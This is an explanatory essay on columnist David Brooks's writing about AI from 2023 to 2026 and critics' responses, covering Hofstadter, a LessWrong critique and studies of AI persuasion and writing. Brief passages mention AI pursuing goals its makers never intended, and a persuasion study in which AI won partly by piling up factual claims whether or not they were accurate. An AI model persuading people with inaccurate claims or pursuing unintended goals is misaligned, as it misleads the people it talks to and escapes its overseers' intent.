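# David Brooks on Artificial Intelligence, 2023 to 2026, and the Replies of Critics

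## Who David Brooks is and what Brooks wrote about AI, year by year

David Brooks is an American journalist and author who wrote an opinion column in The New York Times for 22 years and moved to the magazine The Atlantic at the start of 2026. Since February 2023 he has written often about artificial intelligence (AI), usually to ask what it leaves for people to do and to be. He argues that AI lacks an inner life, meaning consciousness, feeling, desire and a personal history, and that it can harm its users by sparing them the effort of thinking. He has changed his mind more than once about whether AI will surpass people at intellectual work in general, and not only at one narrow task. Critics have attacked him both for underrating the technology and for overreacting to it.

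Brooks came to AI from outside the field. According to Comment's contributor profile, *David Brooks*, he started as a police reporter in Chicago and later worked at The Wall Street Journal as a foreign correspondent, opinion editor and, briefly, film critic. His books, including *The Road to Character* and *How to Know a Person*, are about moral formation, or how people become good and come to understand one another. On 1 February 2026 he began a five-year fellowship at Yale University's Jackson School of Global Affairs. Yale's support also makes possible his weekly video podcast for The Atlantic, according to Wake Forest University's *David Brooks*.

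In *David Brooks on Audacity, AI, and the American Psyche* (2025), a public interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Brooks said his subjects were culture, psychology, sociology and politics. The National Catholic Reporter welcomed his move to The Atlantic because it would give him room for the moral and spiritual questions that increasingly define his work, while Lehmann (2026), in The Nation, saw in that work a long run of lazy stereotypes about culture. As a commentator, Brooks draws his evidence on AI from interviews, reading, talks with students, and his own daily use of chatbots.

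### Language models and ChatGPT

The AI that Brooks writes about is nearly always a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word (or, often, the next fragment of a word). During training, the program receives a stretch of text with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to every word that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to make the real word more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the program can write by picking a likely word, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. In recent years they have also rewarded models for reaching correct solutions in mathematics and programming. Knowing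 that a model produces text by predicting the next word is therefore little help in judging how good the text will be.

Schneier and Cahn describe how people used to have to learn the machine's language to use a computer, first with punch cards, then with typed commands, then with menus. A language model lets the user write as if to another person. OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released one to the public as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a year later the Mercatus Center's *The Fifth Wave* described it as the fastest-growing application in history.

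Brooks had never made technology his beat, but ChatGPT probably interested him because it did work he knew well. Earlier software could do sums and find web pages, while ChatGPT could also write prose, which is Brooks's trade, and essays, which his students hand in. His column *In the Age of A.I., Major in Being Human* took up the subject within three months of ChatGPT's release.

### The sequence, 2023 to 2026

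- February 2023: Brooks advised students to cultivate the skills that machines will not copy, such as a personal voice and empathy.
- July 2023: in a Times column about the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Brooks, until then a "limitationist" (his word for someone who thinks AI will be a fine tool but no match for human intelligence), admitted that Hofstadter's alarm had shaken him.
- November 2023: in The New York Times' *The Fight for the Soul of A.I.* (2023) Brooks asked whether OpenAI could stay true to its mission while making money, and declared the outcome of AI unknowable.
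- July 2024: in another Times column Brooks was reassured, and told readers that AI lacks the depth of a human mind.
- Early July 2025: in a Times column that ran abroad as Oman Observer's *Junk food for the mind* (2025), Brooks warned that AI tempts people to stop thinking.
- 22 July 2025: Brooks told Cowen on stage that he was "unthreatened" by AI, since it has no understanding, judgement, emotion or motivation.
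- June 2026: in an Atlantic essay excerpted in Political Wire's *The People Who Will Thrive in the AI Age* (2026), Brooks took plentiful machine intelligence as given and put the human advantage in volition, the will to make an effort.
- July 2026: Brooks discussed that essay with a Christian audience in The Russell Moore Show's *Do you have what it takes to thrive in the era of AI?* (2026).
- Late August 2026: the public backlash against AI and data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, was a topic in PBS News Hour's *Brooks and Capehart on Trump's 'forever trade war'* (2026).
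- About September 2026: Brooks published an essay on what AI does to the people who use it.
- 2 October 2026: the Trump administration's AI strategy came up in PBS News' *Brooks and Atkins Stohr on GOP vulnerabilities in the midterms* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: the dispute over data centres came up in PBS News' *Brooks and Capehart on Trump's summit with Putin and Xi* (2026).

Brooks was shaken by AI in July 2023, but over the next two years he became undecided and then reassured. By July 2025 he was telling a New York audience that AI will teach people what they are good at by reminding them what it cannot do. The models improved a great deal over those two years, so their capabilities alone can't explain his growing calm.

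Brooks knew about some of those results. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, he described an astrophysicist who had worked on a problem with eight senior colleagues for months and then got a solution from AI in a couple of hours. By contrast, Brooks found the tools "pretty pathetic" for his own work in what he called humanistic inquiry. Cowen then asked how well a leading model would write a 900-word column in Brooks's style. Brooks had not tried it, both because a model could not predict an idea he hadn't had yet and because he was afraid he might be impressed. He had therefore chosen not to run the most obvious test of the most confident claim he made while he felt unthreatened by AI.

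Until June 2026, Brooks moved between worry and comfort but kept asking whether machines would match the human mind. In his Atlantic essay that month, he stopped treating intelligence as the dividing line between humans and machines. "When intelligence is plentiful, volition is valuable," he wrote. In a passage quoted in The Common Reader's *Will Imagination be the Key to Thriving in the Age of AI?*, he also forecast "extreme cognitive polarization" between people who use AI to think more and people who use it to think less. He continued the theme a month later on The Russell Moore Show where, according to the programme notes, he was less concerned with the ethics of the technology than with what kind of people we should be, whatever happens with AI.

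PBS News announced the topics of the autumn broadcasts but not anyone's position on them, so the announcements are no evidence that Brooks changed his mind again. They do show that AI now came up in his weekly political commentary, alongside trade, elections and a summit, as something governments have to decide about. In print he had come close to that kind of question once, three years earlier.

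### The OpenAI column of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, and early the next Wednesday the company announced that it had agreed to reinstate him. The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI* (2023) noted that the full reasons for the firing were still unknown. Brooks's column appeared in print on Friday 24 November, and the Oman Observer reprinted it the next day as *The fight for the soul of AI* (2023).

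OpenAI "was built on distrust", Brooks writes. Its founders made it a nonprofit research laboratory because they did not think profit-driven firms should pioneer AI. It later became what he calls a "fruitful contradiction", a for-profit company under a nonprofit board, with a culture somewhere in between. Many of its people wanted to make discoveries, ship products and do it all safely. Brooks sees the central question in the firing and rehiring as whether such a mixture can last. He asks whether one organisation, or one person, can have a scientist's brain, a capitalist's drive and a regulator's caution, or whether, as he puts it following the Atlantic writer Charlie Warzel, the money will always win.

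Brooks's evidence comes from a visit to OpenAI's offices in May 2023. Technology companies usually let him meet a few executives who stick to their message, but OpenAI put out a sign-up sheet, and anyone who wanted to talk to him could. Many had joined when hardly anyone had heard of the company. The mother of Mark Chen, a researcher who worked on the image generator DALL-E 2, used to call every week to suggest that he stop bumming around and get a job at Google. Joanne Jang, a product manager, had puzzled her parents by leaving Google. Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of staff, called the workforce "earnest," and Brooks agreed. He saw no swagger and concluded that money was not the employees' main motive.

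He also remembers telling himself, "This isn't going to last," because there was too much money involved. However earnest the researchers were, he thought, they were in a race to release products, bring in revenue and be first, whether they knew it or not. They were also torn over safety. Chen recalled feeling apprehensive on the day DALL-E 2 was released about whether the team had got the safety right. Yet everyone Brooks spoke to was devoted to building artificial general intelligence, which could match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said he lay awake at night worrying about how to keep the culture and the mission as the company grew. Brooks calls those words prescient, and ends by asking whether Altman, back in charge with a freer hand, would preserve the contradiction or give in to the pressure to go faster. Brooks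 thought the "literal safety of the world" was tied to the answer.

This reporting is vivid but rather thin. People who signed up to meet a famous columnist are probably not a fair sample of a company, and the prediction that it wouldn't last was published only after the week that seemed to confirm it. Brooks's reading of the firing as a contest between mission and money has also held up only in part. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety.

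A harder problem is that Brooks looks for protection in culture, which he says is slow to build and easy to destroy. The nonprofit board was meant to provide protection when culture failed, but it had just used its power and lost, after a revolt by the employees Brooks had found so earnest. Whether they acted from loyalty to Altman, belief in the mission or concern for their shares, the episode suggests that good people inside a company are a weak substitute for an overseer whose decisions cannot easily be reversed. Brooks says almost nothing about that. Despite his doubts, the nonprofit kept formal control in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit.

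In the middle of the column, Brooks describes the uncertainty about AI's future. AI researchers told him that the work thrilled them because nobody could say what would come next. Rishi Bommasani, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said researchers are supposed to understand what is going on but are instead "constantly being surprised". Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed about where the field was heading. Brooks found the investor Marc Andreessen persuasive on how much good AI would do and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus equally persuasive on how it could all go wrong. He wrote that it was "literally unknowable" whether the technology led to heaven or hell, "and so my attitude about it shifts with my mood."

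Few columnists would print that sentence, and the sequence of Brooks's columns bears it out. It also fits the politics he professes. He told Cowen that one of his two heroes is the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, whose main idea, as Brooks sees it, is modesty about what anyone can know. One might expect a Burkean who can't tell whether AI will bring heaven or hell to ask for caution, perhaps for rules that would hold either way. Brooks asked for neither in November 2023, and eight months later he was reassuring his readers.

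## The claim that AI lacks human depth, and the charge that it underrates AI

Brooks's reassurance in July 2024 returned to an idea from his February 2023 column. He had suggested that the most important thing about AI may be that it shows people what it can't do, and so reveals what they have to offer. This idea works only if there are, and will remain, things AI can't do. Brooks gave reasons in both columns, mostly about AI's lack of an inner life. His critics answer that this lack is a poor guide to what a system can do, judged by its results.

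### Advice to students, February 2023

*In an age of AI, major in being human* (Brooks, 2023) starts with an AI-generated picture that had won a first prize at the Colorado State Fair the previous summer. It shows three singers from behind on what might be an opera stage, surrounded by a fantastical palace. Brooks thought it looked cool at first glance and "kind of lifeless" a second later. He quoted the technology writer L.M. Sacasas, who found that the image began to "devolve rather than deepen" on closer inspection. Brooks thought this was because nobody's passion, pain or longing had gone into it.

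Brooks's judgement that the picture was lifeless is weak evidence, because he already knew that a machine had made it and the fair had given it a prize. Knowing the source can colour a judgement, so careful comparisons of human and machine work hide who or what made each piece.

Brooks advised college students to avoid classes that teach impersonal, linear, generalised thinking, because AI would "crush" them at it, and to look for classes that build skills "that machines will not replicate". One of the six he named was a distinct personal voice, which students could develop by reading George Orwell, Joan Didion, Tom Wolfe and James Baldwin, since AI tends to write like a corporate memo. Another was presentation, such as giving a good speech, connecting with an audience or organising a gathering people enjoy. He also recommended a childlike creativity, citing the psychologist Alison Gopnik,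 who had noticed that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, veered from the banal to the nonsensical, while children somehow find a middle ground.

Brooks thought unusual worldviews, from Epicureanism to Taoism, would be valuable because a program that predicts the next word will supply plenty of conventional thinking. He included empathy because he saw machines as good at patterns across whole populations and bad at "the unique individual right in front of you". The last item on his list was situational awareness, the feel for when to follow a rule and when to break it, which he thought people hold in the body as well as the brain.

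Some of these reasons describe the software of the day. Gopnik's remark was true of GPT-3 but might not have been true of the next model. Others are about what kind of thing AI is, and Brooks seems to have expected those to remain true. He didn't separate the two kinds, and sympathetic readers took the whole list as permanent. Mind Matters' article on the column, *What Can't A.I. Do?*, described the skills as characteristics that AI "will forever fail to embody".

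### The argument of July 2024

A year and a half later, with Hofstadter's alarm behind him, Brooks turned the advice into an argument. He opened *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't* (2024) by saying that he was optimistic because he did not think AI would be as powerful as its evangelists expect. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The human mind is not a computer, and thinking is not information processing.
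2. AI only recombines ideas that people have already put into words or pictures.
3. So the AI "mind" lacks consciousness, understanding, emotion, agency and a worldview formed by one unrepeatable life.
4. So AI will never replace people. It will remain a useful tool, "an ally and not a rival".

Brooks based his opening premise on the Canadian scholar Michael Ignatieff, who had written in the journal Liberties that what people do is a distinctively human kind of reflection, part conscious and part unconscious, part logical and part emotional, rather than processing or computation. Brooks added that when he tells neuroscientists about engineers who say they are building machines that think like people, the neuroscientists call it a neat trick, "because we don't know how people think". That is a fair criticism of the engineers, but it also applies to Ignatieff. If nobody knows how people think,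 nobody can rule out that thinking is a kind of computation.

Brooks's case that AI is shallow draws partly on Angus Fletcher, a scholar at Ohio State University. Fletcher had argued on a podcast that AI can find correlations but struggles with cause and effect, that it works with truth and falsehood but hasn't mastered narrative, and that it is bad at comprehending time. Brooks added that babies learn a great deal that is instinctive and never put into words. He said a program trained on language has access only to what people know consciously.

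The investor Peter Thiel told Cowen that AI would be worse for "math people" than for "word people", because it was improving faster at mathematics than at verbal exercises. Brooks thought this might be good news for liberal arts graduates like himself.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A pocket calculator has no consciousness, emotion or any other inner life, yet it has taken over long division. To get from "AI has no inner life" to "AI will never replace people", Brooks needs a further premise, which he never states, that the things people do can't be done well without an inner life. The gap is harder to see because words such as "understanding" and "agency" each have two meanings. "Understanding" can mean the felt experience of grasping something or the ability to answer hard questions about it, and "agency" can mean having a will of one's own or carrying out a long task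 without help. The list in step 3 is plausible if these words have their first meanings, but the conclusion depends on the second.

Fletcher's points about cause and effect, narrative and time are different, because they concern what AI can do. But they described the systems of about 2023, and Brooks gave no reason to think the weaknesses would last.

His own forecasts also count against the inference. In the same column he predicted that AI would probably be "a fantastic tutor", and that it might make expertise nearly free, so that people in poorly served communities could get medical and legal advice. If a system with no understanding can do the work of a tutor, a doctor and a lawyer well enough to change people's lives, its lack of understanding is not much of a barrier to replacing them. In 2023 he had written that what he learned from his best teachers, their passion and the example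 they set, is knowledge "you'll never get from a bot". This is consistent with his prediction about tutoring only if teachers provide something beyond instruction.

### Ahlqvist's critique

Axel Ahlqvist's *Critique of 'Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't' by David Brooks*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long worried about advanced AI, objects that Brooks says AI will never replace human intelligence but names no testable ability that it will never have. Ahlqvist argues that a machine with every testable human ability and no consciousness could still take people's jobs, because "you are paid for your output and not your experiences". If Brooks thinks that some ability does require consciousness, Ahlqvist writes, he should say which, and a machine that showed the ability should then convince him that it was conscious.

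That is a good challenge, and nothing in the column answers it. Ahlqvist's own example is weaker. When someone asks ChatGPT what it is, it answers accurately, and Ahlqvist counts this as self-awareness in the testable sense, like the kind researchers test for in elephants by marking their bodies and giving them a mirror. But developers train chatbots to describe themselves correctly, so we would expect an accurate answer whether or not the chatbot is self-aware.

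Ahlqvist also offers a positive argument that AI can match people. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. AI could never match it only if evolution had developed some ability that science could never reproduce. Given enough computing power, engineers could simulate a brain, or simulate evolution in a rich enough environment. If only living tissue would do, they could build AI from that. Ahlqvist adds that people once put the Earth at the centre of the universe because it mattered most to them, and that it would be very surprising if no possible mind could surpass the human brain.

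This argument is stronger than Brooks's claim that AI will never be able to replace people. But it doesn't show when AI could replace them, and it gives no reason to think that language models will be able to. Ahlqvist partly concedes this by allowing that Brooks may have meant only the kind of AI that is popular now.

Ahlqvist's last charge is that Brooks tells people not to be afraid without discussing what many experts fear most, which is AI that pursues goals its makers never intended and, if it is powerful enough, threatens human survival. The only harm Brooks mentions is that "bad people" will misuse AI, and Ahlqvist finds it unreasonable that he quotes the poet John Keats before any AI expert. Ahlqvist names three of the four most-cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, as seriously worried, along with the heads of three leading laboratories, and calls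 this arguably a consensus. That is too strong, since the fourth researcher, Yann LeCun, does not believe in such risks. But a columnist who says that people shouldn't fear AI should give some answer to this fear, and the argument about depth can't answer it, because a capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything.

Readers on LessWrong did not much like the post. Ahlqvist, a first-time contributor, noticed the share of downvotes and asked what was wrong. One reader said it was preaching to the choir about "some random guy who's wrong in kinda boring ways". Another asked who David Brooks was and why the site should care what he says, and called the column an "extruded journalism product" by someone with no particular knowledge of AI. A sensible reply was that Brooks is influential, that many of his readers will come to share his opinion, and that many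 other people already hold it independently. The sceptic was not persuaded, but had apparently judged the column from the snippets available without a subscription. Ahlqvist admitted to preaching to the choir.

### What can be said for Brooks

Brooks did hedge, writing that he didn't know where AI was heading and allowing that it is already more powerful than people in some ways. A better defence of him is that Ahlqvist's line about output is true of jobs but not of much else. Brooks was happy to hand AI tasks such as "utilitarian emails to people they don't really care about". This implies that emails to people one does care about are different, and surely they are. A widow who learns that a program wrote her friend's letter of condolence has lost something, even if the letter was well written, because she wanted her friend to have thought about her.

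In cases like this, inner life is part of the thing itself, and no test of the output can show that a machine has supplied it. Most of what Brooks says AI will free people to do, such as taking care of each other and finding kindred spirits, is like this. His claim therefore survives Ahlqvist's challenge but applies more narrowly, to friendship and love, and perhaps to the part of teaching that consists in admiring the teacher. It offers little reassurance to people who sell work to strangers, and the students of 2023 were asking partly about such work.

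### The predictions against the evidence of 2026

Persuasion is a hard test of the skills Brooks told students to build, since it seems to require both presentation and empathy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of language models and people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

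A later experiment compared the models with professional fundraisers raising money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for over seven years. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers raised the average gift by almost 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers. In the opinion experiments, AI still led by 6 points even when the human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions.

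Brooks could fairly reply that none of this looks like depth. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. So the AI won largely by saying more, with no sign of special insight into the individual it was talking to. But this is also a problem for Brooks, because it means that such insight was not needed to win. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from about 13 points to about 2, though the human effect was no longer detectable. All the conversations were typed and between strangers, and the research did not test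 giving a speech to a full room, which Brooks had also recommended.

His prediction that AI would stay a tool is harder to test, because almost anything a person switches on can be called a tool. The Remote Labor Index comes close to testing it by giving AI systems real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3% thirteen months later. Because these are whole jobs, a client who accepts the result has replaced a freelancer rather than given one a tool. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and projects that can be sent out by email leave out much of what Brooks meant by being a good teammate.

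In the same release, Anthropic reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Thiel was right to forecast that mathematics would not be safe from AI. Brooks's hope that words would be safe looks less plausible, given what happened to the debaters.

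Personal voice is the skill closest to Brooks's own trade. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 admired authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three language models got the same instructions and the same twenty sample excerpts. Expert judges, who did not know which passage was which, preferred the human one in 82.7% of cases. On this evidence, Brooks judged AI prose accurately in 2023, since trained readers found ordinary AI prose worse. By contrast, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated general readers favoured the AI passages for writing quality, although they hardly agreed with one another about which ones were good.

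The experts' preference reversed after Chakrabarty and Dhillon took 30 of the authors and trained GPT-4o further on each one's complete works. The experts then preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind the models of late 2026. A machine can therefore replicate a distinct voice, at least for a page, once the writer has published enough books. The experiment does not show that a machine could have originated that voice. The instructions also supplied the content of each passage, so the model had no plot to invent, and Fletcher's doubts about narrative remain open.

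None of these scores test Brooks's claims about inner life. A participant who rates a chatbot as empathetic is reporting an impression, and the chatbot may feel nothing. A blind comparison of two passages can't show whether anyone meant what they wrote. A system that wins every contest could still lack consciousness, emotion, moral feeling and a life that happens only once, and the scores don't rule out that a system that loses every contest has them.

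Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred AI passages. Many no longer trusted their own taste. Some began to see the purpose of writing in the process and the intention behind it rather than in the quality of the result. By 2026 Brooks had moved in much the same direction, arguing that AI cannot desire.

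## Whether AI will surpass people: Hofstadter's challenge and the concession of 2026

Brooks's argument about desire goes back to a phone call in July 2023. He had read in an AI newsletter headline that Douglas Hofstadter had changed his mind about AI. Hofstadter, a professor at Indiana University, had long been a prominent AI skeptic. He won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless matter. Brooks followed the link to a podcast, called Hofstadter to ask about it, and described the conversation in *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*, a New York Times column of 13 July.

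By then Brooks had been a limitationist for a few months. He thought that AI would be an amazing tool for tutoring children or summarising meetings, but that it had no understanding, concepts, emotions, desires or body, and was bad at reasoning about causes.

### What Hofstadter had come to believe

Hofstadter holds that intelligence is the ability to look at a complicated situation and find its essence, which means ignoring nearly everything else about it. People mostly do this by analogy. If you tell Brooks that you didn't read his column, and he answers that he never wanted you to read it, you will think of sour grapes, because you have compared his behaviour with many other cases and found the category it belongs to. Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier, but was now doing it all the time.

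Hofstadter gave Amy Jo Kim a longer version of the argument in *Doug Hofstadter*, the podcast episode that Brooks had heard. In the 1960s Hofstadter wrote a program that strung words together at random according to the rules of grammar. Some of its sentences sounded fairly meaningful, and he wondered what they lacked. He decided that words have meaning when their use follows things in the real world, consistently and over a long time, whereas his program had only put words into slots. Much of what ChatGPT produces passes that test. Hofstadter reasons that if its words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, that ideas imply thinking, and that thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He calls this a slippery slope and says we don't know where on it we are.

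Anyone can check the beginning of this chain by seeing whether a model uses words sensibly in new cases. The end depends on Hofstadter's theory that consciousness comes in degrees, from a bee to a dog to an infant to an adult, and that all thinking brings some of it. Someone who doesn't share the theory can accept that a machine thinks and still deny that it feels anything. Brooks took roughly this position in 2026, but in 2023 he wasn't ready to accept that machines think.

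The speed of progress frightened Hofstadter most. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, while still falling short of it. Now he thought they might soon "eclipse" people, perhaps in five years or 20, though he admitted that he had no idea when.

The systems also worked in a way that Hofstadter thought shouldn't work. A language model chooses each word by passing signals through its network in one direction, from the first layer to the last. The only loop is that each chosen word is added to the text the model uses to choose the next one. Hofstadter's books had argued that loops, especially a mind's ability to represent itself, are central to thought. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, points out that nobody had to build self-reference into today's models, which can discuss themselves because they can discuss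 anything that people write about. Aaronson allows that a follower of Hofstadter could say the loop emerges by itself, but doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* would find this a useful way to think about language models.

Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than Brooks made it sound. Brooks attributed it to the five years since 2018. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post on LessWrong, Hofstadter had been saying such things in private since at least 2014, while sceptics shared his public criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

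### Brooks's reply, and Lanier's help

When technology executives tell Brooks that AI will soon match people, he silently thinks that they may know technology but don't know how deep the human mind is. He couldn't think that about Hofstadter, "a humanist down to his bones" who had written movingly about love. So Hofstadter's words "shook me", Brooks wrote.

Hofstadter was giving up a belief he would much rather have kept, which is more a reason to trust him than to believe his forecast. His knowledge of the mind had not helped him predict machines, as he said himself. The sour grapes test gave Brooks a better reason to be shaken, because AI was now doing what Hofstadter's theory treated as central to intelligence.

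On the telephone, Brooks tried to counter that the bots were "just piggybacking on human thought". He argued that people start building models of the world as babies, and that joy, loss and moral failure shape those models. Much of the resulting wisdom stays unconscious, and some of it turns into language. In his view, the machine gets only the language and recombines what people have written without having lived through any of it.

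All of that may be true without settling what AI can do. Physics students also piggyback on other people's thought, and some go on to correct their teachers. The point about loss and delight is that AI hasn't had a life, and Hofstadter could grant that without changing his forecast.

Brooks drew support from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist often called the father of virtual reality. Lanier had argued in The New Yorker that AI is "an innovative form of social collaboration" rather than a new mind. Longreads' *There Is No A.I* (2023) excerpts his argument that it is most pragmatic to think of AI as a tool, not a creature, because people who treat their inventions as occult objects can hardly be good engineers. Lanier still holds this view, and Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that he now compares a language model to Wikipedia, a huge document assembled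 from many people's work, though the model's contributors were less willing and are less visible. He wants an economy that pays them.

This is mostly advice about how to regard the technology, and it may be good advice. But, as Boran says, the new description changes nothing technically. Brooks needed a limit on what AI can do, and Lanier's description doesn't provide one, since a collaboration of millions could know more and reason better than any one person in it.

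Brooks seems to have partly seen this. He thought he still believed the limitationist view, but "a lot less fervently than I did last week". He wrote that perhaps AI was combining human thoughts in genuinely creative ways, and that perhaps a mind without a body was still some kind of intelligence, in some ways far faster than ours and superior to it.

He then wrote that the uncertainty made him defensive. He wanted to build a wall around the region of the mind where emotions, inspiration and desires come from, and to declare that no machine would ever replicate it. He also imagined a technologist whispering back that it was neural nets all the way down. The passage is unusually candid and is useful context for what he wrote three years later.

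### Cowen's question, July 2025

By the time Tyler Cowen interviewed him in New York for Conversations with Tyler, Brooks was no longer alarmed about AI. He called it a great tool, good as a travel agent for instance, but said that on a subject such as love it draws on whatever random websites have to offer. He had found that he could screen out the rubbish by giving the model a particular voice. He asked what the psychologist Jean Piaget would have thought about a question, and whether Erik Erikson, who also studied how children develop, would have disagreed.

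If a change of wording turns a useless answer into a useful one, the model already had the material for the better one. Eleven months later Brooks was using AI in much the same way, but his opinion of it had changed. He recommended the same trick to readers of The Atlantic as his favourite way of using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which he now treated as "a brilliant librarian".

Brooks didn't ask a model to write one of his columns, partly because he was afraid of the result. He also had the excuse that a model couldn't predict an idea he hadn't had yet. But a model could surpass him as a columnist without predicting his next idea, if it had a better one. Two years earlier, the blogger driftglass (2023) had joked in *Robot Wars!* that the algorithm that generates Brooks's columns was worried about AI taking its job.

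### The concession of June 2026

Most of Brooks's Atlantic essay, which the website Sporting Road reposted, is about how different people will use AI. He turns to what makes humans distinct in the closing paragraphs. Before AI, he writes, many people thought reason and intelligence defined humanity because they set us apart from the animals. But he argues that intelligence can't be what defines humanity, since there will soon be entities "much smarter than us".

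AI can't "hunger for things", he continues. It has no biological needs to push it to grow and explore. More important to Brooks, it has no self. There is no person it used to be and none it wishes to become, and it has no "order of loves", St Augustine's phrase for the ranking of what a person cares about. Brooks sees life as a pilgrimage, and problem-solving as something any computer can do. He therefore thinks the defining features of humans are their drives, which get them through difficulty, and their aspirations, which give them direction.

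Set beside the column of July 2024, the essay looks like this:

| | July 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI will become | Less powerful than its evangelists think; stronger than people in some ways, but narrower | Much smarter than people, and soon |
| Whether it will replace people | Never | So far it has made work more intense; no promise about the future |
| What sets people apart | A kind of thinking that no computation captures | Drives and aspirations |
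| What AI lacks | Consciousness, understanding, biology, self-awareness, emotions, moral sentiments, agency, a worldview from one life | Hunger, a self, a personal history, an order of loves |
| Effect on equality | May make the world more equal, by helping the less accomplished most | May divide society into something like two species |
| What AI teaches people | Who they are, by revealing what it can't do | What it means to be human, by disclosing what it can't do |

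Brooks gave up the forecast that his optimism in 2024 had depended on. He also dropped "understanding" and "consciousness" from his list of what AI lacks. He did not tell readers that he was taking anything back. If anything, the concession was late, since by September Aaronson was writing that AI already outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge.

The bottom row of the table hardly changed, and this is a weakness in the argument. If AI shows what is human by what it can't do, then any ability a machine acquires no longer counts as essentially human, and whatever remains becomes the essence of humanity, so nothing a machine did could count against the idea. Brooks admitted in 2023 that he wanted a wall around the region where desires begin, and his 2026 argument put one there.

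Brooks can fairly reply, though, that he didn't invent the point about desire when his other points failed. Desires were on his list in July 2023, and he told Cowen that AI lacks motivation, among other things. In the same interview he agreed with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that reason ought to follow the passions, and said that our passions are wiser than our reasoning. Someone who believes that should not worry much about a machine that reasons better. Oddly, Brooks spent three years defending human intelligence even though his own psychology had always put the passions first.

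Brooks stops defining humanity by intelligence because humans will not be the only ones to have it. By the same reasoning, hunger can't define humanity either, because dogs and crows hunger for things too. He needs the rest of his list, the wish to become a certain kind of person and the ranking of loves, which do seem to be beyond a crow. The Common Reader agrees that AI can't hunger but would add imagination, because people find motivation in picturing themselves as someone they are not yet. A language model can write such a picture for anybody who asks, but if Brooks is right, it has no stake in whether the picture comes true.

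### Pursuing a goal without wanting anything

Brooks's maxim that volition is valuable when intelligence is plentiful holds only if AI doesn't also supply volition. That depends on whether "desire" means a felt craving, like hunger, or a state that keeps steering behaviour towards a result when circumstances change.

Researchers can test whether a model has an internal state that steers its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent, a model that takes actions, navigating simple grid worlds to reach a target. Its performance varied with task difficulty but held up when the researchers changed details irrelevant to the goal. It also coped with worlds that had several goals, where it had to achieve one to reach another. Inside the model, the researchers found a kind of map of where the agent and target were.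 Before the model reasoned, its internal states also held longer-range plans, which afterwards narrowed to the next move.

The researchers call the behaviour initial evidence of goal-directedness. That is about right, because cues that only resembled goals biased the agent's choices, and a grid is much simpler than an office. Still, the result leaves Brooks with an awkward choice between accepting that a system can pursue a goal without desire and accepting that an AI can feel desire.

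Brooks anticipates part of this. He grants that reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the high-scoring kind more likely, puts "a few reward-like mechanisms" into a thin layer of the model, but he says the rest predicts and does not desire. We can't conclude much from the layer's thinness, because a little training of this kind can change what a model does with everything it has learned, and what the model does is all that matters to the person waiting for the work.

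Brooks's argument still holds for the choice of goal, since somebody put the target on the grid. He wants schools to ask their students what is "truly worth wanting". An agent that will work tirelessly towards any target may offer suggestions, but a person still has to answer that question. Brooks has a case if volition means caring which goal one pursues and having to live with the result. If it means persistence, machines already have some of it and will probably get more.

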